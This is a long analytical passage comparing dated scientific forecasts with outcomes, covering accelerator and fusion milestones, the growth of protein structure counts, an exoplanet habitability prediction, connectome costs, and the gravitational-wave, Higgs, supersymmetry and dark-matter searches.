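In 1954, Enrico Fermi made the most famous forecast from the accelerator trend. He extrapolated to 1994 and imagined a ring around the Earth with 2 tesla magnets and a beam of 5 × 10^15 eV hitting a stationary target, equivalent to a collision energy of 3 TeV. Nobody built the ring, and colliding beams made it unnecessary. The LHC used them to pass 3 TeV in 2010, 16 years later than Fermi had forecast.

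| Milestone | Date once given | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 TeV collisions (Fermi, 1954) | 1994 | 2010 |
| Power-plant triple product in a tokamak (1969–1995 trend, extended) | about 1998 | not reached |
| Ignition at NIF (its first campaign) | 2012 | 2022 |
| First plasma in ITER (2006 plan) | 2016 | now 2034 |
| First plasma in SPARC, a private tokamak | 2025 | 2027, in the 2025 tables |
| Start of building the CEPC | 2027 | not approved |

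Every projected date was too early. Among projects that reached construction, ITER's date was the furthest off. Between the 2006 agreement and the 2024 schedule, the planned start of experiments slipped by 18 years, although the new plan starts with a more complete machine. Full operation with deuterium and tritium is now due in 2039. NIF's laser was ready in 2009, and its ten-year delay came instead from implosions that performed worse than computer models had predicted.

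Accelerator energy and fusion performance both followed their trends for decades before progress slowed. The slowdown came around 1990 for accelerators. For fusion, it came in the late 1980s or early 1990s, depending on how strictly one interprets the slower progress after 1984.

### How far more money would have carried the lines

The lack of a sponsor explains the timing of the breaks in both trends rather well. Governments decided in the 1970s to build TFTR and JET, which set the fusion records of the 1990s. The Soviet Union and the US proposed what became ITER in 1985, but the US left the project in the late 1990s, the remaining partners cut the design to about half the cost, and the agreement to build it came only in 2006. For about 20 years nobody commissioned a larger tokamak. The SSC is an even clearer case, because Congress cancelled it during construction.

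For accelerators, though, more money could only have delayed the departure from the Livingston line. Collision energy on the line grows 19% a year, and without a new type of machine, cost rises roughly with the length of the ring, while CERN plans on a constant budget. To reach the line's 2,000 TeV today with the LHC's magnets, CERN would need a ring about 3,700 km around. The SSC would have kept physicists on the line until about 2004, and after that they would have needed another invention like alternating gradients or colliding beams. The main candidate, acceleration by waves in a plasma, is still unproven for colliders, according to the CERN Council's strategy. More funding might have led to its development sooner, but this can't be tested.

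The fusion gap was smaller. In 1995 tokamaks had reached about a third of the triple product a power plant would need, and physicists had a fairly good idea of how to close the gap. Heat takes longer to escape from a bigger plasma, so ITER's designers expect a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds in TFTR's record shot. SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, is designed to use stronger magnets to hold a plasma four times as dense as ITER's, with a confinement time of 0.77 seconds. Earlier funding would probably have brought the next record forward by many years, though ITER's delays after 2006 suggest that even a funded machine would have been late. NIF's gain rose from 0.01 in 2013 to 4.13 in 2025 with better targets and somewhat more laser energy, so progress did not always require a new machine.

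Private investors are now paying for some of the machines that governments put off. In August 2026 the company Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research campus in Albuquerque and signed an agreement to collaborate with NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency. SPARC's projected triple product is 6.2 × 10^21, nearly eight times TFTR's. If SPARC reaches this value in 2027, it will end a 32-year pause.

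## Dated forecasts of protein structures, habitable planets and brain maps

Most of the missed dates for accelerators and fusion reactors depended on whether governments would pay for a single machine. Protein structures come from thousands of laboratories, so no single cancellation can ruin a forecast of their number. Several scientists have published curves fitted to such counts, and enough years have passed to check them. Forecasts from two other fields, the search for planets like Earth and the mapping of brains, were about things that had never happened before.

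### Dickerson's formula

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. For decades biologists worked out these shapes almost entirely by X-ray crystallography, in which they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays through it, and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. The first high-resolution structure, of the muscle protein myoglobin, appeared in 1960.

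In 1978 the crystallographer Richard Dickerson put the number of solved structures at about 132. He fitted a formula to the number of new ones each year:

n(y) = e^(0.19y)

Here y is the number of years since 1960, and n doubles every 3.6 years. Adding up the years gives the total:

N(y) ≈ (e^(0.19y) − 1) / 0.19

The biophysicist Stephen White writes that this growth rate implied about 13,000 structures by 2001, a prediction he calls remarkably accurate. Biologists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The table compares the formula's predictions with the yearly figures for X-ray structures in *PDB Statistics*, published by the archive's US centre, RCSB PDB.

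| Year | New structures, formula | New structures, archive | Total, formula | Total, archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 116 | 19 | 600 | 193 |
| 1990 | 299 | 135 | 1,570 | 493 |
| 2001 | 2,416 | 2,382 | 12,700 | 13,792 |
| 2005 | 5,167 | 4,428 | 27,200 | 28,727 |
| 2010 | 13,360 | 7,156 | 70,300 | 60,391 |
| 2025 | 231,000 | 10,083 | 1.2 million | 200,520 |

In 1990 the archive held less than a third of the predicted total, which made the forecast look like a failure, but the archive was a poor record of what laboratories had solved. It held only 42 structures at the end of 1978, when Dickerson counted 132. *Trendspotting in the Protein Data Bank* (Berman, Narayanan and colleagues, 2013) reports that crystallographers agreed on guidelines for depositing data in 1989, and that journals then began to require deposition. New X-ray releases rose from 162 in 1991 to 1,067 in 1994.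 Some of that increase probably came from structures that laboratories had solved earlier but withheld.

*Notes of a protein crystallographer* (Abad-Zapatero, 2012) reanalysed the growth in the number of solved protein structures. According to Berman and colleagues, it found that growth stayed surprisingly close to Dickerson's prediction through 2005 and slowed somewhat between 2006 and 2010. The slowdown is much easier to see in the yearly numbers than in the total. In 2010 crystallographers added about half as many structures as Dickerson's formula gave, but the total was only 14% lower than predicted, since most of it dated from before the slowdown. From 2016 to 2025 they added roughly 10,000 a year, with no upward trend.

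The archive's total also includes repeat structures of the same protein. Berman and colleagues found that the proteins with the most entries included lysozyme, an enzyme that crystallises easily, and the HIV protease, a drug target. About 70% of entries had a small molecule attached to the protein. A laboratory that tests 50 candidate drugs on one protein can add 50 entries without finding a new protein shape.

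### Electron microscopes and a date for the end of X-rays

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) removed the need for a crystal. Researchers freeze a thin film of protein solution, photograph many thousands of copies of the molecule with an electron microscope, and use software to combine the images into a three-dimensional shape. In the 2010s, better detectors and software made the method precise enough to show atomic detail. The number of structures solved by methods other than X-rays rose from 666 in 2015 to 6,302 in 2025, and cryo-EM supplied most of the increase.

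A new technology thus continued the growth as an old one flattened, as happened with hard drives and accelerators, but it did not restore the old rate. Across all methods, RCSB PDB counted 7,742 new structures in 2010 and 16,385 in 2025, a doubling in about 14 years, while Dickerson's formula doubles in less than four.

The plateau in X-ray structures prompted Beale (2020), a crystallographer, to ask in *Macromolecular X-ray crystallography* whether the method would outlast his career. He first tried a rule that uses only a thing's age and assumes that it is being observed at a random point in its lifetime. Counting from 1960, the rule gave a 68% chance that X-ray crystallography would end between 2030 and 2321. He found that range useless, so he fitted a bell curve to the yearly number of X-ray structures, which had just fallen two years running. The fit put the end of the method at 2063,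 plus or minus one year.

Beale didn't believe the date, noting that the fit had almost no data on the falling side of the curve. Later figures went against the date too. X-ray releases set a record in 2020, and in 2025 they were slightly above their 2017 level. He had also suggested that the 121,996 X-ray structures in the archive by 2017 might be more than half of all there would ever be. At 10,000 a year, the total will pass twice that number around 2030. The one-year margin covered only the uncertainty in placing a bell curve, but the larger question was whether the data followed one.

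### Shorter forecasts for the same archive

Two forecasts from the 1990s were less accurate than Dickerson's, although they were based on far more data and reached only half as far ahead. Allen, in *Structural database holdings*, expected over 120,000 structures by 2010 "if present trends continue". Allen, Cole and Verdonk (2006), in *Statistical inferences*, started from a total of about 8,500 in mid-1999, which was doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, there would have been about 385,000 structures after another 11 years, but they knew the pace couldn't last and forecast only "more than 100 000". The actual total at the end of 2010 was 69,486. Dickerson's formula, by then 32 years old, gives 70,300, though it was too high for X-ray structures alone.

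The growth rate measured in the 1990s was misleading because the deposit rules had just taken effect and the archive was catching up. Allen and his colleagues discounted the rate heavily, but their forecast was still too optimistic.

Berman and colleagues made a much better forecast. Using the rate of increase since 2000, they expected the archive to grow from 85,000 structures in 2012 to 134,000 by the end of 2017. It reached 136,161. Part of this accuracy came from the structures already in the archive, but the forecast of new ones was also close, with 49,000 predicted against about 50,000 added.

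### White's two curves for membrane proteins

Membrane proteins sit in the fatty layer that surrounds a cell, where they pass signals and move substances in and out. They are hard to study because they tend to fall apart or clump when biologists remove them from the membrane. The first high-resolution structure of a membrane protein came in 1985, 25 years after myoglobin's.

White's laboratory kept a list of membrane protein structures that counted each protein once. By the end of 2003, 18 years after the first structure, the list had 75. Dickerson had written his letter 18 years after the myoglobin structure, so White repeated Dickerson's analysis. The number of new structures each year followed n = e^(0.14y), where y is the number of years since 1985. From this, White expected the total to pass 100 in 2005 and reach about 2,200 by 2025.

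In August 2026 mpstruc, the online version of the list, contained 2,041 unique proteins. *Highlighting membrane protein structure and function* (Li, Egea and colleagues, 2021) gave 1,203 for January 2021, so the list has grown by about 150 a year and would have held about 1,950 at the end of 2025, 11% below White's figure of 2,200. At the present pace it will reach 2,200 in the second half of 2027, about two years later than White forecast 22 years ahead. The forecast for 2005 was probably right too. *An analysis of oligomerization interfaces in transmembrane proteins* gives 393 proteins for April 2013, and steady growth from 75 to 393 would have passed 100 around the middle of 2005.

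White also fitted a second formula to the same data, this time to the running total:

m(y) = e^(0.242y)

He used the exponential formula, e^(0.242y) with y counted in years from 1985, only for the near future, where it agreed with the other formula. It gives 78 structures for 2003, close to the actual 75. For 2025 it gives about 16,000, eight times the number biologists found.

The two formulas diverge because both start from one structure in 1985. A running total that starts at one needs an exponent of about 0.24 to reach 75 in 18 years. Yearly numbers that start at one only have to climb to about 12 a year for their sum to reach roughly 75, and an exponent of 0.14 is enough for that. A total always grows fast in percentage terms at first, simply because there is so little to add to. If the yearly numbers grow exponentially, the percentage growth of the total falls towards theirs as time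 passes:

growth rate of N = a · e^(ay) / (e^(ay) − 1)

With a = 0.14, the total's growth rate is 0.28 after five years, 0.15 after 18 years, and almost exactly 0.14 after 40. A single exponential fitted to the early totals therefore overestimates long-run growth.

A forecaster in 2003 could have discovered this from the soluble proteins, the easier kind that Dickerson had counted. White's formula for the total number of soluble protein structures over the first 18 years has an exponent of 0.289. Extended to 2001, it gives about 140,000 structures, ten times the actual number.

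Even the better formula, White's yearly one, now grows faster than the membrane total. It has a constant doubling time of five years, whereas the total doubled about every 3.9 years between 2003 and 2013 and every 4.8 years from then to 2021, and has since grown at a rate that would take 7.3 years to double it. Because the formula grew too slowly at first, the errors had largely cancelled by 2025, but it will overestimate the total if growth stays near 150 proteins a year.

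### Predicted structures

Meanwhile, biologists obtained structures for most membrane proteins without solving them in the laboratory. In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. By 2022 its public database covered more than 200 million proteins. An estimated 20 to 30% of genes in most organisms encode membrane proteins, including more than 5,000 human genes, according to *Comparing 2 crystal structures and 12 AlphaFold2-predicted human membrane glucose transporters*. Laboratories have still solved structures for only 2,041 membrane proteins, counting versions of the same protein from different species separately.

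Whether this counts as early depends on the milestone. White forecast the number of experimental structures, which AlphaFold2 did not directly increase. If read as a forecast of when biologists would have a usable shape for most membrane proteins, his figure was decades too late. Predicted structures do not fully replace experimental ones, because they are less reliable for flexible regions and usually show only one shape of a protein that moves between several. AlphaFold2 learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, so the archive's growth helped bring about a milestone whose date no extrapolation of that growth would have predicted.

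### A habitable planet by May 2011

By 2010 astronomers had found several hundred planets around other stars. Arbesman and Laughlin (2010), in *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet*, used 370 of them to forecast when someone would announce a planet like Earth. They gave each planet a score between 0 and 1:

H = H_T(a) · H_T(b) · H_M

The first two factors depend on the planet's temperature, calculated at its average distance from its star (a) and at a slightly smaller distance that allows for an oval orbit (b). They are close to 1 between 248 and 398 kelvin and drop to almost nothing outside that range. The temperature is that of a bare surface with the star directly overhead, so it is higher than a planet's average. Calculated this way, Earth's is about 394 kelvin. The third factor depends on mass and is 1 for a planet of Earth's mass, 0.8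 for twice that, 0.44 for three times, and about 0.01 for seven times. Since the score ignores the atmosphere, it is an upper limit on how habitable a planet might be.

Arbesman and Laughlin then had to allow for two kinds of chance. Astronomers had found most of the planets from the wobble each causes in its star, which gives only a minimum mass because the tilt of the orbit is unknown. They might also have found different planets if they had looked at other stars. Each run therefore drew a random tilt for every planet found by its wobble, then picked 370 planets at random from the list, allowing repeats (a bootstrap). It then fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of 1 to the best score from each year. The predicted discovery date was when the curve reached 0.999.

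Over 10,000 runs, the median predicted discovery date was early May 2011, seven months after the paper's publication. The estimated chance of a discovery was two-thirds by the end of 2013, 75% by 2020 and 95% by 2264.

The data contained hardly any information about the date. Most of the 370 planets scored zero, and the highest score, for Gliese 581 d, was about 0.01. In the one run that Arbesman and Laughlin describe in detail, the fitted curve has a steepness of 28.78 per year, so it climbs from 1% to 99% in less than four months, between December 2010 and April 2011. The last planets in the data date from the middle of 2010, before the curve starts to climb. A curve that stayed near zero until 2030 and then rose steeply would have fitted the scores about as well. Arbesman and Laughlin acknowledge that their fits were extremely sensitive to the starting values given to the fitting software.

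Their own checks should have made them more cautious. When they narrowed the range of acceptable temperatures to 50 kelvin on either side of the midpoint, a range that would exclude Earth, the predicted date moved to early May 2010, which was before they had downloaded the data. When they used only the 62 planets that astronomers had detected by the dip in a star's light as the planet passed in front of it, the method produced no date. They still judged an error of a month in either direction to be reasonable.

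Four later announcements could count as the milestone. The scores below come from putting the published masses and orbits into Arbesman and Laughlin's formula.

| Planet | Announced | Mass (Earth = 1) | Score | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gliese 581 g | September 2010 | at least 3.1 | about 0.4 | probably doesn't exist |
| Kepler-186f | April 2014 | not measured | none | only its size is known |
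| Proxima b | August 2016 | at least 1.3 | about 0.98 | true mass could be higher |
| TRAPPIST-1e | February 2017 | about 0.7 | about 0.98 | orbits a very dim, active star |

The announcement of the planet Gliese 581 g would have fulfilled Arbesman and Laughlin's forecast days before their paper came out, if a planet three times as heavy as Earth counted. Other astronomers couldn't find it in their data. A 2014 study traced both its signal and that of Gliese 581 d, the planet with the best score in their list, to magnetic activity on the star.

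Kepler-186f is the first planet of nearly Earth's size found in the zone where liquid water could exist. The Kepler space telescope measured how much light the planet blocked, from which astronomers can calculate its width but not its mass. Arbesman and Laughlin's score can't be calculated without a mass, so the planet has no score, though a rocky planet of that size would get a high one.

Proxima b is therefore the first planet that clearly meets their definition, and its discovery came five years and three months after the predicted date. They had put the probability of a discovery by then at between two-thirds and 75%, so their full distribution allowed for it. But they also concluded that the discovery was likely by the end of 2013, and by that standard it came late.

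The date of the first habitable planet's discovery depends heavily on the definition of "habitable". *Earth Similarity Index and Habitability Studies of Exoplanets* (2018) mentions a 2005 proposal that planets of 0.1 to 10 Earth masses can keep an atmosphere suitable for life. By that standard, Gliese 581 d would have qualified when astronomers announced it in 2007, three years before the forecast. If the definition requires a detected atmosphere and detected water, nobody has found a habitable planet yet.

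### Maps of whole brains

Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), plotted the resolution of brain scanners as another exponential trend. He expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain during the 2020s by traveling through its smallest vessels. No such robots are close to use. Scanners outside the head have improved, but they still can't distinguish individual neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

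In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for emulating a brain, or building a computer model that reproduces its inner workings. They thought mapping every neuron and its connections would need only modest improvements in microscope resolution, and that automating the scanning and image processing would be harder. If models of neurons' electrical behaviour were detailed enough for this, they expected that human brains could be emulated before the middle of the century, and those of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

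The brain maps made so far used the method that Sandberg and Bostrom favoured, which destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram of all the connections is called a connectome.

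The first connectome, published in 1986, was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The first connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons, followed in 2024, and there are now several. Software has traced the neurons in whole larval zebrafish brains, and people are still correcting the results. The largest finished map of mouse brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain.

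Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects, mainly because of faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons. That is a halving about every five years. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human's 80 billion would cost $8 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more branched, so correcting the AI's tracing of each one takes longer.

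Cutting the cost of a mouse connectome to $100 million would take six more halvings, which at the old pace would last until the late 2050s. The number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years between the worm and the fly, and nine more doublings would reach a mouse in the early 2060s. Sandberg and Bostrom's timetable requires the mouse map in the 2030s or very soon after, since an emulation would have to come after the map. But each extrapolation rests on only two points, and the AI that removed much of the hand labour is recent, so the cost may now be falling faster than its average since 1986.

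Storing the images is another expense. If each image point covers 4 by 4 nanometres and each slice is 40 nanometres thick, the 420 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain contain about 6.6 × 10^17 points. At one byte per point, that is two-thirds of an exabyte, or about 660,000 terabytes.

Sandberg and Bostrom were right about which part would be difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues still name the correction of traced neurons as an important bottleneck, particularly for mammals. It is too early to judge the roadmap's dates for mammals and humans. Kurzweil's date for scanning from inside the brain is three years away, and the prediction will almost certainly fail.

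### Why some forecasts came closer

Putting each of the numerical forecasts in terms of time makes their errors comparable:

| Forecast | Years ahead | Date given | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dickerson, 13,000 X-ray structures | 23 | 2001 | 2001 |
| Allen, 120,000 structures | about 13 | 2010 | 2016 |
| Allen and colleagues, 100,000 structures | 11 | 2010 | 2014 |
| White, 2,200 membrane proteins | 22 | 2025 | about 2027, at the present pace |
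| White's running-total curve, 16,000 membrane proteins | 22 | 2025 | after 2100, at the present pace |
| Berman and colleagues, 134,000 structures | 5 | end of 2017 | late 2017 |
| Arbesman and Laughlin, first Earth-like planet | 0.6 | May 2011 | August 2016 |

Arbesman and Laughlin's forecast had the shortest horizon and missed by nine times that length. It was for a first event, whose date can depend on whether somebody happened to observe a particular star, or on which definition one adopts. A count of solved proteins is less sensitive to both. If one laboratory fails to solve a protein, others solve theirs, and a dispute over whether two entries are the same protein barely changes a total of thousands. Arbesman and Laughlin also had no series of partial successes to extend, since almost every planet scored zero, whereas Dickerson had 18 years of rising numbers.

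Among the forecasts of counts, a short horizon helped most when the growth rate came from a long, steady period, as it did for Berman and colleagues. Allen had a shorter horizon than Dickerson but missed by more because he extrapolated from the surge of the 1990s. Even a good formula eventually becomes inaccurate as the horizon grows, and Dickerson's was almost exact after 23 years but six times too high after 47.

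The choice of curve mattered most. White's two formulas were fitted to the same 75 proteins and agreed to within a few structures in 2003, yet their forecasts for 2025 differed sevenfold. The quality of the fit would not have shown a reader which to use. A better reason for caution was that the same running-total method had already been off by a factor of ten for soluble proteins.

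## Cases where a better instrument did or did not bring the expected discovery

Arbesman and Laughlin predicted the discovery of the first Earth-like planet without any estimate of how common such planets are. Physicists who design a gravitational-wave detector or a collider usually have a theory of what it should find, and can calculate how good the instrument has to be. The instruments in this section mostly improved as planned or better. Some led to the expected discovery, while others have improved for decades without it.

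### Gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that heavy objects give off as they circle each other and merge. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, looks for them with lasers running along two perpendicular 4 km arms at each site. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other by far less than the width of a proton. LIGO and its European partner Virgo had run for years without a detection when *Predictions for the Rates of Compact Binary Coalescences* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2010) forecast what an upgrade called Advanced LIGO would find.

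LIGO measures the amplitude of a wave, which falls in proportion to distance. Halving the detector's noise therefore doubles the distance at which it can register a merger. The volume of space within reach grows eightfold, and so does the number of mergers per year. If the noise halves every six years, the detection rate doubles every two. For neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars, the number of detections per year is

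N = R · (4π/3) · (D/2.26)³ · 0.0116

Here R is the number of mergers per year in a galaxy like the Milky Way, and D is the greatest distance, in megaparsecs (Mpc, 3.26 million light years), at which LIGO can detect a merger in the best possible position. Dividing by 2.26 allows for mergers in worse positions, and 0.0116 is the number of galaxies like the Milky Way per cubic megaparsec.

Abadie and colleagues estimated a likely rate of 100 mergers per galaxy per million years. The original LIGO had a horizon distance of 33 Mpc, which covers about 150 galaxies and gives roughly one detection every 50 years, so its lack of detections was expected. Advanced LIGO's planned horizon distance of 445 Mpc covers about 370,000 galaxies and gives nearly 40 detections a year.

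R was the weak point of the forecasts. For pairs of neutron stars, astronomers had extrapolated it from three known pairs in our galaxy. Nobody had observed a pair of black holes, so those estimates came from simulations of how stars evolve. The table gives the 2010 forecasts, with the likely value after each range, and the merger rates in *GWTC-4.0* (2025), an analysis of the detections up to January 2024. A cubic gigaparsec is a billion cubic megaparsecs.

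| Merging pair | Forecast detections per year | Forecast mergers per cubic gigaparsec per year | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two neutron stars | 0.4 to 400, likely 40 | 10 to 10,000, likely 1,000 | 31 to 361 |
| Neutron star and black hole | 0.2 to 300, likely 10 | 0.6 to 1,000, likely 30 | 22 to 143 |
| Two black holes | 0.4 to 1,000, likely 20 | 0.1 to 300, likely 5 | 13 to 17 |

Ranges this wide are easy to satisfy, but even the low ends of all three add up to one detection a year. At its planned sensitivity, Advanced LIGO would therefore probably have made a detection within a few years.

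The upgraded LIGO detectors first detected gravitational waves on 14 September 2015, within days of starting to take data and at less than half their planned reach. The waves came from a merger of two black holes of roughly 36 and 29 solar masses, while the forecast had assumed 10 solar masses each. In Abadie and colleagues' formula, a wave's amplitude grows with mass to the power 5/6, so LIGO can detect a pair three times as heavy about 2.5 times as far away, which covers about 15 times the volume. Black holes also merge at about three times the rate the forecast gave as likely.

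The detection rate then rose much as the cube law implies. LIGO and Virgo found three mergers in the four months of their first run, eight in the nine months of the second, 79 in the eleven months of the third, and 128 in the first eight months of the fourth, or about 190 a year. *Compact Binary Coalescences in the Band of Ground-based Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2009) correctly predicted a first detection within a few years, followed by "tens or even hundreds" a year.

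Abadie and colleagues trusted their forecast for neutron-star mergers most, but it was the least accurate. They forecast that Advanced LIGO at full sensitivity would find 40 a year, whereas the measured rate implies between one and 14. By January 2024 it had found two, in 2017 and 2019. Astronomers also saw the first in ordinary light. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which extends the catalogue through the second part of the fourth run, reports no confident sighting in ordinary light for any of the newer mergers.

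### The Higgs boson

The LHC, CERN's proton collider, had an even stronger theoretical case. By the 1970s physicists had a theory of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay and is carried by particles called W and Z bosons. The theory needed something to give these particles mass, and the simplest candidate was a new particle, the Higgs boson.

In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker calculated what happens when two W bosons collide. Without a Higgs boson, the calculated probability of scattering keeps rising with energy until it passes 100%, which is impossible. A Higgs boson cancels the rise, but only if it is light enough. *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (2021) gives their limit as

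m_H < √(16πv²/3) ≈ 1 TeV

where m_H is the mass of the Higgs boson and v is 246 GeV (0.246 TeV), a constant physicists had already obtained from measurements of the weak force. *Physics searches at the LHC* (2009) adds that nature would not really break the rules of probability. The simple calculation would stop working, and physicists expected the resulting effects to be large enough to see at the LHC.

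According to what physicists call a no-lose theorem, a collider that could explore energies of about 1 TeV would find a Higgs boson or whatever took its place. *Strong WW interactions at the LHC* argues for an open mind because nothing fundamental required the Higgs boson to exist. In the worst case, it says, the LHC would produce only a slight excess of W pairs, which would be difficult but not impossible to observe.

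Two earlier arguments of this type had already proved correct. The first theory of the weak force, Enrico Fermi's, breaks down at about 4πv, or 3 TeV, so something new had to appear below that energy, and physicists found the W boson at 0.08 TeV. The discovery of the bottom quark implied that it had a partner, the top quark, which physicists found in 1995. *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs* (2015) notes that both the top quark and the Higgs boson turned up considerably later than physicists had expected. Such arguments put an upper limit on the energy a collider needs, but they don't predict the date of a discovery, and the date of the LHC depended on governments.

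On 4 July 2012, the two largest experiments at the LHC announced a new particle with a mass of 125 GeV, an eighth of the 1977 limit. The machine was then running at 8 TeV, a little over half its design energy. Later measurements have matched the predicted properties of the Higgs boson.

After that discovery, the argument could no longer guarantee another. *Behind the Standard Model* (2019) says that no further no-lose theorem is available and calls this the end of "the age of guaranteed discoveries". The 2021 paper proposes a replacement that would apply only if physicists first measure the Higgs boson interacting with other particles slightly differently than the theory predicts. The W calculation would then go wrong again at some higher energy, and new physics would have to appear before that.

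### Supersymmetry

Many physicists expected the LHC to find superpartners, the heavier partners that the theory of supersymmetry predicts for every known particle. The main reason for expecting them at the LHC's energies was naturalness, the idea that a theory shouldn't need very large numbers to cancel almost exactly without an explanation.

The Higgs boson's mass raises this problem because other particles contribute to it. The largest contribution comes from the top quark and is roughly

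δ(m_H²) ≈ 3Λ²/8π²

where Λ is the energy at which some new theory takes over from the present one. If Λ is 10 TeV, the contribution is more than 200 times the measured value of m_H², so other terms would have to cancel it to within about one part in 200. In supersymmetry the superpartners contribute with the opposite sign, and the two sets nearly cancel. What remains depends on how heavy the superpartners are, so their mass roughly takes the place of Λ.

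How heavy superpartners can be depends on how much coincidence a physicist will accept. By this rough formula, the top quark's superpartner should weigh at most about 0.65 TeV if the contribution may be no larger than m_H² itself, 2 TeV if it may be ten times as large, and 6.4 TeV if it may be a hundred times as large. Complete models usually give lower limits, but these differ between models and still depend on the tolerance chosen.

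Naturalness had worked at least once before. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used a similar argument to estimate the mass of the charm quark shortly before experimenters discovered the particle. Supersymmetry was also attractive because it makes the strengths of three of the basic forces meet at one very high energy, and because in many versions its lightest new particle would be a good candidate for dark matter.

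The LHC has found no superpartners. In common simplified models, its experiments have ruled out superpartners of the top quark up to about 1.2 TeV and those of the gluon, the carrier of the strong force, up to more than 2 TeV. These results exclude many of the versions of supersymmetry that theorists liked best in the 1990s and have made the theory less attractive. They don't exclude it entirely, because superpartners could be heavier than any collider can reach. In contrast, if the LHC had found neither the Higgs boson nor anything in its place, that would have shown that the calculation behind the no-lose theorem was wrong.

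### Dark matter

Galaxies contain far more mass than their stars and gas account for, and physicists call the rest dark matter. For decades the favourite explanation was the weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP, and the lightest superpartner would be one. If WIMPs fill the galaxy, they pass through Earth all the time, and one should occasionally hit an atomic nucleus and make it recoil. Experimenters put a large, very pure target deep underground, away from cosmic rays, and wait for such a recoil.

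The expected number of recoils per unit of target mass and time is roughly

R = ρ · σ · v / (m_χ · m_N)

as Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hunting dark matter*. Here ρ is the density of dark matter around the Sun, v is its speed, m_χ and m_N are the masses of the WIMP and the target nucleus, and σ is the cross-section, the effective area that the nucleus presents to the WIMP. Astronomers know v fairly well and ρ to within a factor of two. Nobody knows m_χ or σ.

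A search that finds nothing still gives an upper limit on σ for each possible mass. If a value of σ would produce 2.3 recoils on average, the chance of seeing none is 10%, so experimenters reject that value with 90% confidence. Without background events, doubling the exposure (target mass multiplied by time) halves the limit.

This metric has improved faster than any other physics metric in this section. *The Dark Matters at ICRC 2025* (Crnogorčević, 2025) reports that limits on σ tightened by about eight orders of magnitude in four decades, halving every 18 months. The pace has held up recently. *A Detailed Look at the First Results from the Large Underground Xenon* (Akerib, Araújo and colleagues, 2014) describes the first experiment to get below 10⁻⁴⁵ cm², in October 2013. Its successor, LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a tank of 10 tonnes of liquid xenon in South Dakota, announced its latest general limit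 in August 2024. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) gives it as 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² for a WIMP of 40 GeV, about 43 times the mass of a proton. The limit halved about every 15 months between the two results. Exposure rose 150-fold, and cleaner detectors and better analysis probably account for most of the remaining improvement.

LZ is ahead of its plan. *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026) gives LZ's goal as 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² after 1,000 days of data, around 2028. A reported limit can beat an experiment's expected sensitivity by luck, but LZ has clearly performed as its designers promised.

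No experiment has conclusively detected dark matter. For more than two decades, the Italian experiment DAMA/LIBRA has reported a signal that rises and falls each year. Dark matter could cause this pattern as Earth circles the Sun, but Kahlhoefer and colleagues point out that, under the usual assumptions, that explanation conflicts with the results of many experiments that are more sensitive.

The xenon detectors have started to find neutrinos from the Sun, which knock into nuclei much as a light WIMP would. Crnogorčević reports that two of them, XENONnT and PandaX-4T, have seen signs of these neutrinos at 2.73 and 2.64 sigma. Sigma measures how unlikely a result is to come from chance, and physicists require five to claim a discovery. No shielding stops neutrinos, so experimenters can't remove this background. It slows the search for WIMPs, because doubling the exposure also doubles the number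 of false signals. Neutrinos produced in the atmosphere will also slow the search for heavier WIMPs once detectors are larger.

In September 2026, LZ's physicists announced a possible exception, a single high-energy recoil. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reports its significance as 2.6 sigma, with about a 0.5% chance that known backgrounds explain it, and quotes the experiment's spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell: "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter." A physicist on the team told Penn State that outliers usually turn out to be background on closer inspection, but this one hasn't so far.

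The 248 keV event doesn't look like an ordinary WIMP because, as Mahapatra and Paul (2026) explain in *Boosted or Inelastic?*, there was no excess at lower energies. Ordinary WIMPs should produce exponentially fewer recoils as energy increases. For a 200 GeV WIMP hitting xenon, the approximate formula in Kahlhoefer and colleagues' review gives about 40 recoils below 60 keV for every one above 248 keV. Mahapatra and Paul consider two explanations. The dark particle might have to enter a slightly heavier state when it hits a nucleus, which rules out gentle collisions, or it might be light but moving at nearly the speed of light.

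Theorists offered many other explanations within weeks. *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) cites about a dozen papers from that September, whose proposals range from particles that release energy in the collision to neutrons that disappear. If more events like it appear, the discovery will have come at an energy and through a type of interaction that the standard forecast didn't include.

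### Forecasts with a limit and forecasts without one

The successful physics forecasts were for searches that could not go on indefinitely. Lee, Quigg and Thacker calculated the maximum energy needed, and the lowest plausible merger rates gave a minimum number of detections. Once physicists had planned an instrument that went past the relevant limit, they could use the trend in its sensitivity to estimate when to expect a discovery.

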